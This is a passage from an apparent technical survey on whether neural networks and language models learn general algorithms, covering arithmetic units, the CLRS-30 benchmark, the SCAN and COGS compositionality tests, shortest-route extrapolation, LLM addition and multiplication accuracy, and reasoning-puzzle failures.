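The network without the penalty has a two-step error of about 2% at both 100 and 1,000 nodes, so it seems to extrapolate if judged by graph size alone. But when it is applied repeatedly, its errors accumulate, unlike those of the sparse network. The gap was also large on a different test set with cycles and graphs in which all nodes are connected (0.288 without the penalty and 0.006 with it). For shortest paths, the number of steps is a difficult quantity to vary, like the length of a carry chain in addition.

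### Units built for arithmetic

In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), Trask and colleagues applied the same idea to arithmetic. They found that most ordinary networks could fit the training data, and many also did well on new numbers in the same range, but not outside it. Networks built from functions with a limited output range, such as tanh, failed especially badly, even with very strong supervision on a simple task.

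Their remedy has two parts. The neural accumulator multiplies the inputs by weights and adds the results, so it can only compute linear functions. Its weights have an unusual form, which *Stealing Black-Box Functionality Using The Deep Neural Tree Architecture* (2020), a later work that uses these units, writes as

$$\mathbf{a} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad W = \tanh(\hat{W}) \odot \sigma(\hat{M})$$

Here $\hat{W}$ and $\hat{M}$ are the numbers that training adjusts, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\sigma$ is now a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The tanh factor lies between −1 and 1. When both factors are near their limits, each weight is close to −1, 0 or 1, so the unit subtracts an input, ignores it or adds it. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) describes this as an inductive bias that lets people tell from a weight which operation the unit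 performs.

The neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU, adds a second path for multiplication, which applies the same weights to logarithms:

$$\mathbf{m} = \exp\big(W \log(|\mathbf{x}| + \epsilon)\big), \qquad \mathbf{y} = \mathbf{g} \odot \mathbf{a} + (1 - \mathbf{g}) \odot \mathbf{m}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents a logarithm of zero, and the learned gate $\mathbf{g}$ selects between the paths. For inputs 3 and 4 and weights of 1, the first path gives 3 + 4 = 7 and the second gives $e^{\ln 3 + \ln 4} = 12$. On the second path, a weight of −1 divides by that input. In terms of linear alignment, the logarithm and the exponential supply the nonlinear part of multiplication, so training only has to learn a weighted sum.

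Inside the training range, the two units performed as their design suggests. The accumulator's error was less than 0.00001 on sums but 0.469 on products, where the NALU's error was 0.000003. Results outside the range were mixed, and in one experiment both units underestimated a denominator and made significant errors.

The NALU also loses the sign of its inputs when it multiplies, because it takes their absolute values, so it turns −3 times 4 into 12. *Neural Power Units* (2020) reports earlier findings that the logarithm makes training so unstable that the chance of learning addition or multiplication can fall below 20%, and that learning division is practically impossible. One successor to the NALU gave addition and multiplication separate weights, added a mechanism to recover the sign, and restarted training when the error stopped falling. Neural power units avoid these changes by calculating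 with complex numbers. The logarithm of −3 is then $\ln 3 + i\pi$, so the sign is kept and the product with 4 is −12.

These units show that building in the right operation doesn't guarantee that training will use it. A NALU can represent multiplication exactly for all positive numbers, apart from the effect of the tiny $\epsilon$, yet most training runs may still fail. When a run succeeds on much larger numbers, that is strong evidence that it multiplies, because the unit can represent few other functions that would fit the training data. But training only had to choose among a few built-in operations.

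### Thirty classical algorithms

A network designed for one algorithm may be useless for another. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), by Veličković and colleagues, allows a broader test with thirty algorithms from a standard textbook, including sorting, searching, string matching and many graph algorithms. In the usual setup, known as CLRS-30, networks are trained on problems with at most 16 items and tested on problems with 64. The data also include hints, the intermediate states of each algorithm. Training on hints resembles training on execution traces, as in the Neural Programmer-Interpreter.

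The first five models' scores varied greatly between algorithms. On shortest paths in graphs without cycles, they scored between 66% and 97%. On quicksort, one model scored 73% and the others between 6% and 38%. All five scored below 30% on the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes. They scored below 25% on finding strongly connected components, the groups of nodes that can all reach one another along directed edges.

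Floyd-Warshall keeps a distance for each pair of nodes $a$ and $b$ and repeatedly checks whether a route through some middle node $k$ is shorter:

$$d(a,b) \leftarrow \min\big(d(a,b),\; d(a,k) + d(k,b)\big)$$

An ordinary graph network keeps a vector for each node, so it has no obvious place to store distances between pairs of nodes. *FloydNet* (2026) describes a network that keeps a state for every pair and updates it using intermediate nodes. With a separate model for each of the thirty tasks, it averaged 96.64% overall and between 86.2% and 100% in each category of algorithm. The researchers also tested it on problems with up to 256 items.

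Mohsenvand (2026, *Attention at Absolute Zero*) reports slightly higher scores than FloydNet's with a network that also works on pairs but is trained without hints. A version trained separately on each task averaged 97.04% over three seeds, and a single network trained on all thirty tasks averaged 97.20%. Ten of FloydNet's thirty scores come from runs with hints, and the separately trained version beat FloydNet's runs without hints by 2.2 points. Choosing a suitable version for each task raised the average to 97.98%, but Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results.

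The design responds to three known problems on larger inputs: softmax spreads its weight more widely, the gaps between scores shrink, and small errors build up when a network repeats its layers. In its strictest form, Mohsenvand's layer keeps only the best candidate and the number of ties, compares counts, and passes on single bits. This version uses numbers only in comparisons, so it treats 3, 8 and 5 the same as 3,000, 8,000 and 5,000. Twelve of the thirty algorithms have outputs that depend only on such comparisons, and this version was right on every test input for nine of them. The results for depth-first search, which explores a graph by following each path as far as possible before turning back, were exact on every test graph with 64, 96 or 128 nodes.

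Mohsenvand trained networks to find the largest item in sets of at most 16 items. With exact counting, they were right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384, for all ten seeds. A version trained with approximate counting fell to 42% at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand kept its weights and switched to exact counting, accuracy returned to at least 99.96%. The failing network had therefore learned the right comparisons, and its errors came from imprecise counting. Joulin and Mikolov's stack networks had likewise learned their procedure, but this became clear only after rounding.

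The remaining errors on CLRS-30 have different causes, which an average over its thirty tasks doesn't separate. Small training graphs rarely contain some of the cases needed for strongly connected components. Finding such cases and adding them to the training data raised the score from 90.0% to 97.1%. String matching needs a count that the layer can't store, so more data would probably not help. Mohsenvand attributes the failure on optimal search trees to training, which doesn't find the necessary recursive step.

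### When the designer supplies the hard step

In each of these cases, the designer built part of the algorithm into the network. The last column of the table shows what the network still had to learn.

| Task | Built into the network or its input | Left for training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Rounds, neighbours and the minimum | Adding a distance and a weight |
| Motion of stars | The inverse-square term and the sum over stars | Multiplying by a constant and adding the old velocity |
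| Products | Logarithm, exponential and weights between −1 and 1 | Choosing the inputs and the multiplication path |

If a shortest-path network with a built-in minimum is right on much larger graphs and weights, that is strong evidence that the trained network implements a general algorithm. The architecture rules out most heuristics that could have passed by accident, and if the penalised training error is low enough, Nerem and colleagues' theorem rules out the rest. But it would be misleading to say that training discovered Bellman-Ford, because the designer supplied the loop, the restriction to neighbours and the minimum. Training found only that the distance and the edge weight should be added with equal coefficients. Jegelka's *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the architecture already encodes much of the algorithm's structure and that the remaining update is much simpler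 to learn than the whole. Position coupling similarly supplied the matching of digits in networks trained to add.

Defenders of these designs can reply that every learner needs an inductive bias to choose among the functions that fit its data. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) treats the architecture's bias as crucial for learning classical algorithms. Even a plain ReLU network has such a bias, since it continues every curve as a straight line beyond the training range. On this view, building a minimum operation into a network gives it a better assumption.

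A bias doesn't disqualify a result, as the reply says, but biases differ in how much of the answer they contain. A preference for few non-zero weights could help with many tasks, while taking a minimum over neighbours suits shortest paths and would be a poor choice for counting neighbours. Xu and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that finding the right non-linear step often requires expert knowledge or an extensive search over models. Someone who already knows that Bellman-Ford solves the task could run it without training a network.

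Alignment helps more when the algorithm is only partly known. One task in the 2019 experiments was a variant of the shortest-path problem in which the cost of each move was an unknown function of the objects' properties. No textbook program could solve it without first learning that function. Graph networks with four rounds reached 94% on new problems, and doubling the training data from 40,000 to 80,000 examples helped them far more than it helped Deep Sets.

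How strongly a result supports the claim that a network learned an algorithm therefore depends partly on when the designer chose the bias and how many tasks it serves. One network that handles thirty algorithms is better evidence than thirty networks that each have a part designed for one algorithm, although its designer also knew the benchmark. Researchers can measure how much a built-in step contributes by removing it and training again, as Xu and colleagues did when they replaced the minimum with a sum. Both versions did well inside the training range, but only the one with the minimum extrapolated, so the minimum accounts for most of the extrapolation.

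## New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional extrapolation tests a network on inputs whose parts all appeared in training, but never in that combination. These inputs can be outside the training range without being longer than the training inputs. Hu and colleagues ran this kind of test with the block of sums they left out of training.

Much of the research on new combinations uses small artificial languages. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced the best-known one, SCAN. A network reads a command in simplified English and has to write the matching sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times.

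SCAN has four verbs (walk, look, run and jump) and two turning commands. Directions and the words "opposite", "around", "twice" and "thrice" expand these into 102 phrases. A command is either one phrase or two phrases joined by "and" or "after", so the number of commands is

$$102 + 2 \times 102^2 = 20{,}910$$

Every word has the same effect wherever it occurs. For any phrase $x$, the actions for "$x$ twice" are the actions for $x$ written two times. Someone who knows these rules and learns what "jump" means can carry out every command that contains it.

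### Four tests on the same language

Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network, with five seeds each, and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table gives the average accuracy of the best design on each test.

| Test | Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Longer outputs | The 16,990 with up to 22 actions | The 3,920 with 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
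| New use of "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and other commands in full | "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| New use of "jump" | "Jump" alone, and other commands in full | "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

The random test mostly requires joining two familiar phrases. Even when Lake and Baroni trained on 2% of the commands, every phrase in the test set had also occurred in training, about eight times on average. One network design got 54% of the remaining commands right after training on 2% and about 93% after training on 4%.

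The test on longer outputs also contains new combinations. "Jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions by itself, so no training command could include it. About 80% of the test commands contain a phrase like this, with a verb, "around" and "thrice". A low score could therefore come from the length, the missing combination or both. When Lake and Baroni blocked the end marker until the output had the right length, the best design's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping too early explains only part of the failure.

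The difference between "turn left" and "jump" probably comes from the training outputs. A network that never sees "turn left twice" still writes LTURN in many contexts, for example in answer to "walk left", but it writes JUMP only in answer to "jump" on its own. Its internal vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", but its vector for "jump" was not close to any of them.

Even on "turn left", where the network had a good score, its behavior didn't fit the rules well. In one typical run, it got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined another phrase to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but also made unsystematic errors, and concludes that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

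### Ordinary settings that change the result

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, showed that routine training choices caused some failures on such tests. In one of their datasets, COGS, a network must turn English sentences that use familiar words in new roles into logical formulas. The original study reported 35% accuracy for a transformer trained with early stopping, which ends training when the score on ordinary held-out examples stops improving. Turning off early stopping in the original code raised the accuracy to 65%.

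Early stopping works poorly here because nearly every network soon reaches 100% on the ordinary examples, while its accuracy on new combinations can keep rising for a long time. With other changes, including a smaller scale for the position vectors, Csordás and colleagues reached 81% on new combinations. They found that changing the random seed in the original code from 1 to 2 cut its accuracy to 2.5%, but their own result was stable across seeds.

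These improvements are weaker evidence because COGS has no validation set for new combinations, so Csordás and colleagues had to compare settings on the test set itself. They warn that this risks fitting the settings to the test, and recommend that future datasets include a separate validation set for new combinations.

One transformer tested on SCAN used relative positions instead of absolute ones and shared the same weights across layers. Sharing weights should help with new combinations, because an operation learned in one layer is then available in all of them. When trained on commands that required up to 26 actions, this network got every longer command right, compared with 29% for a standard transformer with absolute positions. With the original limit of 22 actions, it got only 20% right. The lower limit excludes commands such as "jump around left thrice" from training, so relative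 positions seem to have solved the problem of length but not that of combinations missing from training.

On CFQ, a dataset of questions that a network has to turn into database queries, the gains were limited to longer queries. Accuracy on queries longer than those in training rose from about 66% in earlier work to 81%. Other CFQ tests combine familiar pieces in unfamiliar ways, and on those every transformer variant averaged about 20%, compared with 19% in earlier work.

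### What one context can teach

In the "jump" test, the training set contains only one command with that word, "jump" by itself, which Lake and Baroni repeated until it made up about a tenth of the training. The test contains 7,706 commands that combine "jump" with other words. The training data fits equally well whether "jump" is a verb like "run" or a complete command that never takes "twice", like "hello" in English. Only a prior assumption can favour one of these possibilities, as in Kripke's rule-following problem.

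Lake and Baroni recognised this difficulty and added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. The network got 38.3% of the other "jump" commands right with 8 of these examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. They conclude that lack of evidence only partly explains the failure, since a learner that followed rules would need very few examples to see that "jump" is a verb. That seems right, but 32 commands are only about 0.4% of those with "jump", so the network was also far from learning each case separately.

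*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) reduces the problem by testing only words that the network has met in many contexts. For example, the training commands include "around left" and many uses of "right", and the test includes "around right". Recurrent networks still failed, and this failure is harder to excuse than the one on "jump" because the training data give evidence that "right" behaves like "left". The test still assumes that "around right" is regular, though, and English has plenty of exceptions to regular patterns, such as "went" instead of "goed".

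Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, raise a different concern about SCAN. They found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse task, turning actions back into commands.

### Keeping one rule when another is broken

Researchers can state a similar question mathematically for formal languages. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained networks on languages that combine two rules. In one of these languages, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, with all the a's first. They then gave each network the start of a string that broke the order rule, such as bbaab, where adding one more a would still make the numbers equal.

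The training data do not determine the next letter. The probability of a letter $x$ after a prompt $p$ is

$$P(x \mid p) = \frac{P(px)}{P(p)}$$

and no string in the language starts with bbaab, so both the numerator and the denominator are zero. A network could learn to balance the letters or never to write an a after a b. Both habits are right for every string it trained on, but they disagree about bbaab. Mészáros and colleagues propose resolving such cases with a prior that gives more weight to explanations that a shorter computer program can express. Their ideal learner is impossible to compute exactly, so they treat it as a standard for judging networks.

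On this language, the transformer balanced the letters in 65.7% of cases, the LSTM in 37.6% and a network that picked letters at random in 15.4%. These are the highest accuracies during training, averaged over five seeds. The LSTM had a slightly lower error on ordinary test strings, so that error would not have predicted which network balanced the letters more often. In a small pilot study, people were better at keeping the letters they added in order than at balancing their numbers.

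The ranking changed with the language. When the rules required an even number of a's after a run of b's, the LSTM always followed this rule on prompts that broke the order, while the transformer did so only 6.7% of the time. But the transformer followed it on only 15.8% of ordinary prompts, so it had not learned the rule, and its low score on the prompts that broke the order is not evidence about extrapolation.

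Seeing more of the problem at once doesn't always help a model learn the intended rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that solve each subproblem separately with models that write a single chain of thought. With enough data, the chain-of-thought models perform as well within the training domain, but the single chain also contains more information that a wrong rule could use, and this rule can be simpler to describe than the right one.

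### Training on many small languages

A network can learn from other languages the missing assumption that new words usually combine like old ones. Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, trained networks on a series of small translation problems instead of one, and they solved several of the SCAN tests. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, developed this into a method called meta-learning for compositionality. The network trains on a changing stream of small tasks, each of which requires it to combine words according to rules. Baroni's example, in ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, is a network that knows "twice", sees the new verb "to tiktok" and immediately understands "to tiktok twice".

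The method used a standard architecture. Of seven models compared with human participants, it was the only one as systematic and as flexible as people. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did worse on the same task at the time than both the method and the participants, according to a press article by Devitt. The method's performance refutes the claim that networks of this kind cannot combine words systematically.

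This success is weaker evidence that ordinary training produces a general rule. Lake and Baroni stress that the behaviour comes from the training data, not from the architecture. The new test languages resemble those in the training stream, so much of the success lies strictly inside the training range. The method doesn't automatically handle unpractised kinds of generalization, and it failed on the parts of SCAN and COGS that test longer or more deeply nested inputs.

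### Products assembled from stored pieces

Multi-step arithmetic can also be treated as a combination of familiar parts. To multiply 7 by 49, a network has to compute 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then compute 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents such a calculation as a graph whose nodes are the intermediate results. The depth of the graph is the length of the longest chain of steps from the input to a result.

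"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking neighbours. Without extra training, GPT-4 got 59% of products of two 3-digit numbers right. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the trained sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out the intermediate steps did not help outside the training range, and neither did continuing for 420,000 training steps, which cost $50,000.

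Dziri and colleagues argue that the models match parts of a new problem to calculations stored from training and assemble an answer from these pieces. They found that the partial calculations in a problem had appeared more often in training when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. The models often got the last digit right even when the product was wrong, and this digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Among correct answers to 4-digit by 2-digit problems, a size absent from training, 82.3% had at least one mistake in the written steps.

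Each of these findings has another possible explanation. A model that ran the right procedure but had learned some steps poorly would also do better on calculations that were common in training. As in Barman and colleagues' addition experiment, the mistakes in the written steps show that the model did not get its answer from them, but not what it did instead. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' internal activity and acknowledge that they could establish only correlations.

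The contrast between matching and calculating also has a problem. The school method for addition matches stored pieces too, namely the 200 cases for a single column. It is general because the pieces are single steps and the procedure can join them in any order. The evidence would have to show that the models store larger pieces that they can't take apart.

Dziri and colleagues add a theoretical argument about errors. If a model gets each step wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and an error later corrects itself by chance with probability at most $c$, then the probability $s_n$ of a correct result after $n$ steps satisfies

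$$s_n \le (1 - \epsilon - c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

If a model makes independent errors with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and never corrects them, it completes $n$ steps correctly with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.01%, it would still complete 100 steps correctly 99% of the time. The error rate therefore determines how many steps the model can reliably complete, and the exponential decline alone can't show that the model lacks the algorithm. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) starts from the same calculation for models that chain short blocks of reasoning, and examines whether training on combined blocks can prevent this decline.

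The 2023 scores come from models of that year, and later work weakens the conclusion that transformers are inherently limited on such tasks. Cho and colleagues trained networks with coupled positions and a scratchpad on products of numbers with up to 10 digits, and the networks got most products of 20-digit by 15-digit numbers right. The designers supplied the matching of digits, but the result shows that a transformer can combine multiplication steps for numbers well beyond the sizes it trained on.

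### New maps and longer routes

Most of these tests combine familiar parts in new ways and use longer sequences at the same time. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, separated the two with a task in which a transformer must write the shortest route between two places on a grid as a series of moves east, west, north or south. The transformer writes the route directly, without working out distances in a scratchpad or with the Bellman-Ford update.

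The network first trained on random walks over all the maps and learned which places were neighbours. It then learned shortest routes on only one map. On the other maps, it found over 90% of the shortest routes when they were no longer than the routes in training. The places and the rule were both familiar, but the network had never applied the rule to those places. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, which describes a closely related experiment, compares this to someone who learns to find short routes in New York and then does the same with a map of Paris.

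The network did much worse on longer routes, whether or not the map was new. Tong and colleagues considered two explanations. Ordinary errors could add up over a longer route, or the network might be able to solve two short routes but not produce the long one that joins them. They split each long route into two halves, both within the training length, and tested the halves separately.

| Length of the route | Whole route right | Both halves right | Whole route right when both halves are right |
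|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 30 | 77.4% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| 31 to 40 | 53.0% | 79.6% | 58.9% |

If errors in the halves were the only problem, the network would have got nearly 80% of the longest routes right. It got 53%, and it failed on about two in five of the routes whose halves it could solve. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability. New positions are an unlikely cause, because the random walks were much longer than the routes. However, the halves are easier than the whole in one respect, because the researchers supply a place in the middle that lies on a shortest route. The network might apply its rule stably and still have trouble heading for a distant goal.

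Several changes to training and testing did not remove the decline. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for each correct route, made training more stable but never beat the best result from ordinary training on examples. Generating ten routes and choosing the shortest raised the scores, but they still fell with length. Adding a few routes of 32 and 34 moves, about 1% of the training data, brought accuracy at length 30 to nearly 90%. With those routes added, length 30 is inside the training range, so this result isn't extrapolation.

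Success on new maps depended on which questions were in the training data. With a small training budget, a network trained on one solution each for many pairs of places reached 94% accuracy on new maps, compared with 82% for one trained on up to 32 solutions each for fewer pairs. The share of the map's places included in the training data limited the accuracy the network could reach, and adding more pairs of the same places could not make up for the missing places.

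Other studies in this section show the same independence between the two kinds of extrapolation, and in both directions.

| Study | New combinations | Longer inputs or outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Over 90% on new maps | 53.0% on routes of 31 to 40 moves |
| Lake and Baroni (2023) | Matched people on new words | Failed on the SCAN and COGS length tests |
| Csordás and colleagues, on CFQ | About 20% | 81% |

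A network that passes one test may therefore have learned a rule that is general in only one respect. Tong's network seems to treat all maps alike but not all distances, and the transformers on CFQ can write longer queries but cannot rearrange their parts.

Even a change in size can have different effects depending on its direction. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) keeps the kinds of puzzle the same and changes only the size of their grids. Three model designs lost between 40.4 and 58.5 percentage points when they trained on small grids and were tested on large ones. When they trained on large grids and were tested on small ones, two lost 13.6 and 6 points, and the third gained 11.1.

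## Language models whose training data are unknown

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers generated the training data themselves, so they knew which lengths and combinations the data included. Companies that train large language models rarely publish the training text. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many 30-digit sums were in GPT-5's training data, so a researcher who tests it on such sums can't tell whether they are outside the training range.

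Even slight doubt about this weakens the evidence from a correct answer. In the earlier illustration, a network with only heuristics passed a hard test with probability 0.02, and a pass raised the probability of the algorithm from 0.2 to 0.92. Suppose that heuristics would pass with probability 0.9 if training had covered the tested lengths, and that there is a 10% chance that it had. Heuristics then pass with probability

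$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.108$$

and a pass raises the probability of the algorithm to only 0.68. If the chance is 50%, a pass raises it to only 0.33.

Length is also harder to measure. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, so numbers with 19, 20 and 21 digits all take seven tokens, and adding one digit may not lengthen the input. Many models can write out intermediate steps or run a program before they answer, so a correct sum may come from the program.

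### Fine-tuning and worked examples

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of teaching a pretrained model a task from short examples. One is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training. The other is putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing the weights.

"Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models" (Anil et al., 2022) describes fine-tuning four versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, with between 244 million and 64 billion weights. The models were trained to compute parity on strings of up to about 20 bits and tested on strings of up to 40. They did well at the training lengths and much worse beyond them, and size made little difference. The same happened when the models had to work out the final value of a variable in short programs.

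In another experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones was always right on new strings in that range, but on average it did no better than guessing on strings with fewer or more ones. New positions can't explain this failure, because all the strings were the same length.

Fine-tuning with a scratchpad that recorded the running parity also failed on longer strings. Anil and colleagues then padded the strings and scratchpads to a fixed length, so that the next bit was always about the same distance away. This helped, but the models still had serious trouble. On long strings, they made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they got right on short strings. Anil and colleagues attribute these mistakes mainly to the extra bits in the input, which draw attention away from the relevant one.

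Worked examples were more successful. The researchers rewrote parity as a story in which people take turns to flip a coin or leave it alone. They showed the largest LaMDA, with 128 billion weights, a few solved cases of about four turns. Without fine-tuning, it could then write out 20-step solutions with accuracy well above chance. The format probably helped, because each turn had a number and a person's name, which the model repeated in its solution. It could therefore find the next turn by matching labels, as with index hints.

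Anil and colleagues concluded that models can learn some skills better from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning. But LaMDA's training range was set by its original training text, not by the prompt, and that text very probably contained many longer lists and step-by-step accounts. The examples in the prompt may only have indicated which existing skill to use. Going from 4 steps in the prompt to 20 therefore doesn't measure how far the model extrapolated.

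### Accuracy by number of digits

Bie and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on adding numbers with 1 to 100 digits. At each length, they used 100 random sums and asked for only the answer. All six models' accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

Accuracy declined as the sums got longer, but models sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because every token then holds three digits. A drop in accuracy from 60 to 61 digits therefore doesn't mean that the model has reached the end of its training range.

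Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were wrong carries in columns that add to 9 or 10. Most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes came from misalignment, which means adding the numbers with one of them shifted by one or more places. The usual shift was three places for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o but one place for the Gemini models. Bie and colleagues attribute this difference to how each model's tokenizer splits up digits. Zhou and colleagues divided addition into finding the matching digits and handling carries, and large models have trouble with both.

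Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum. Its remaining errors came from not using the script or from copying the result incorrectly.

Written reasoning also makes a large difference. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gives models' scores with maximum reasoning and with little or none, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits are right. The scores combine all the problems for each operation, so they don't show how accuracy changes with length.

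| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, maximum reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |

GPT-5's reasoning setting changes how much the model writes before it answers, but not its weights. The score of 14.2% on multiplication therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 lacks a procedure for multiplying. The model wrote too little before answering to carry one out, as we would expect from the limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute.

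When language models multiply without writing out their reasoning, their limit seems to lie between three and five digits. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of 3-digit multiplications this way, but that even the most capable models cannot solve 5-digit ones.

Small models begin to fail at multiplication with shorter numbers than larger models do. *Close enough?* (2026) allowed five small open models at most ten tokens for each answer, too few to show any working. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of products of two 2-digit numbers right, 18% when one number had three digits, 2.6% when both did, and 0.8% for 3-digit by 4-digit products. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% right on problems up to 2 by 2 digits and 26.5% on 3-by-3-digit problems.

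### Many narrow rules for short sums

Accuracy curves don't show how a model calculates. Nikankin and colleagues, who proposed the "bag of heuristics", examined the internals of Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on arithmetic. They first used activation patching to find the important components. For example, while the model processed 226 − 68, they replaced one component's output with its output for another prompt, such as 21 + 17. If this made the right answer, 158, much less likely, the component was important.

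In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position. The small feedforward networks in the middle and late layers then work out the answer there. To measure how much of the model's behaviour these parts explain, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of everything else with its average over many prompts and calculated

$$F = \frac{S_{\text{parts}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{model}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

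$S$ is the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any answer. It is measured with only the selected parts working, with none of them working, and with the whole model. The average of 96% means that the right answer's score stayed close to the highest, not that the selected parts solved 96% of all problems. The test used only prompts that the full model had answered correctly.

For each operation, the researchers then examined the 3,200 most important neurons in the middle and late layers and matched 91% of them to patterns they had defined in advance. Some neurons respond when a number or the answer lies in a certain range, some when it leaves a certain remainder after division, and others when its digits fit a pattern. The researchers counted a neuron as a match if at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most strongly fit the pattern.

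Switching off neurons supported the explanation. When the researchers switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on prompts that fitted that type's pattern, and by less on other prompts. They also tested Pythia at stages of its training from step 23,000 to step 143,000, and at every stage, switching off 25 neurons per layer that fitted the prompt brought accuracy close to zero. Pythia therefore doesn't seem to have learned a column procedure first and later replaced it with the heuristics.

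Most of these experiments used numbers from 0 to 300, and each number and answer was a single token, so the model had no separate columns of digits to add. Llama-3 receives a 30-digit number as ten or more tokens. To add two such numbers, it has to line up blocks of digits and carry between them, which the experiments don't test. A bag of heuristics that adds two blocks correctly could be one step in a general algorithm, as the 200-entry table is one step in column addition. With three-digit blocks, the table would have 1,000 × 1,000 × 2, or two million, entries.

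The label "heuristic" is also broad. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 2 would count as a heuristic, even though a network that added column by column would also have to find the last digit. The findings are good evidence that these models don't add short numbers digit by digit, but they don't show what the models do with long ones.

Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that receive one digit per token might work differently. *Close enough?* provides some evidence about one such model, Qwen3.5-2B. When the model got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A carry that is off by 1 changes the digit's parity, so such slips can't explain most of these errors. The model seems to track parity separately from the digit itself, much like the neurons that respond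 to remainders. The effect was weaker in a smaller Qwen model and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it may not be typical.

### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether failures on larger puzzles showed a lack of general reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size could be varied. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row swap sides in at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's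 agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, and that size differed greatly between puzzles.

| Puzzle | Size at which models collapsed | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
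| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

Putting the solution method in the prompt did not change the puzzle size at which the models' accuracy collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

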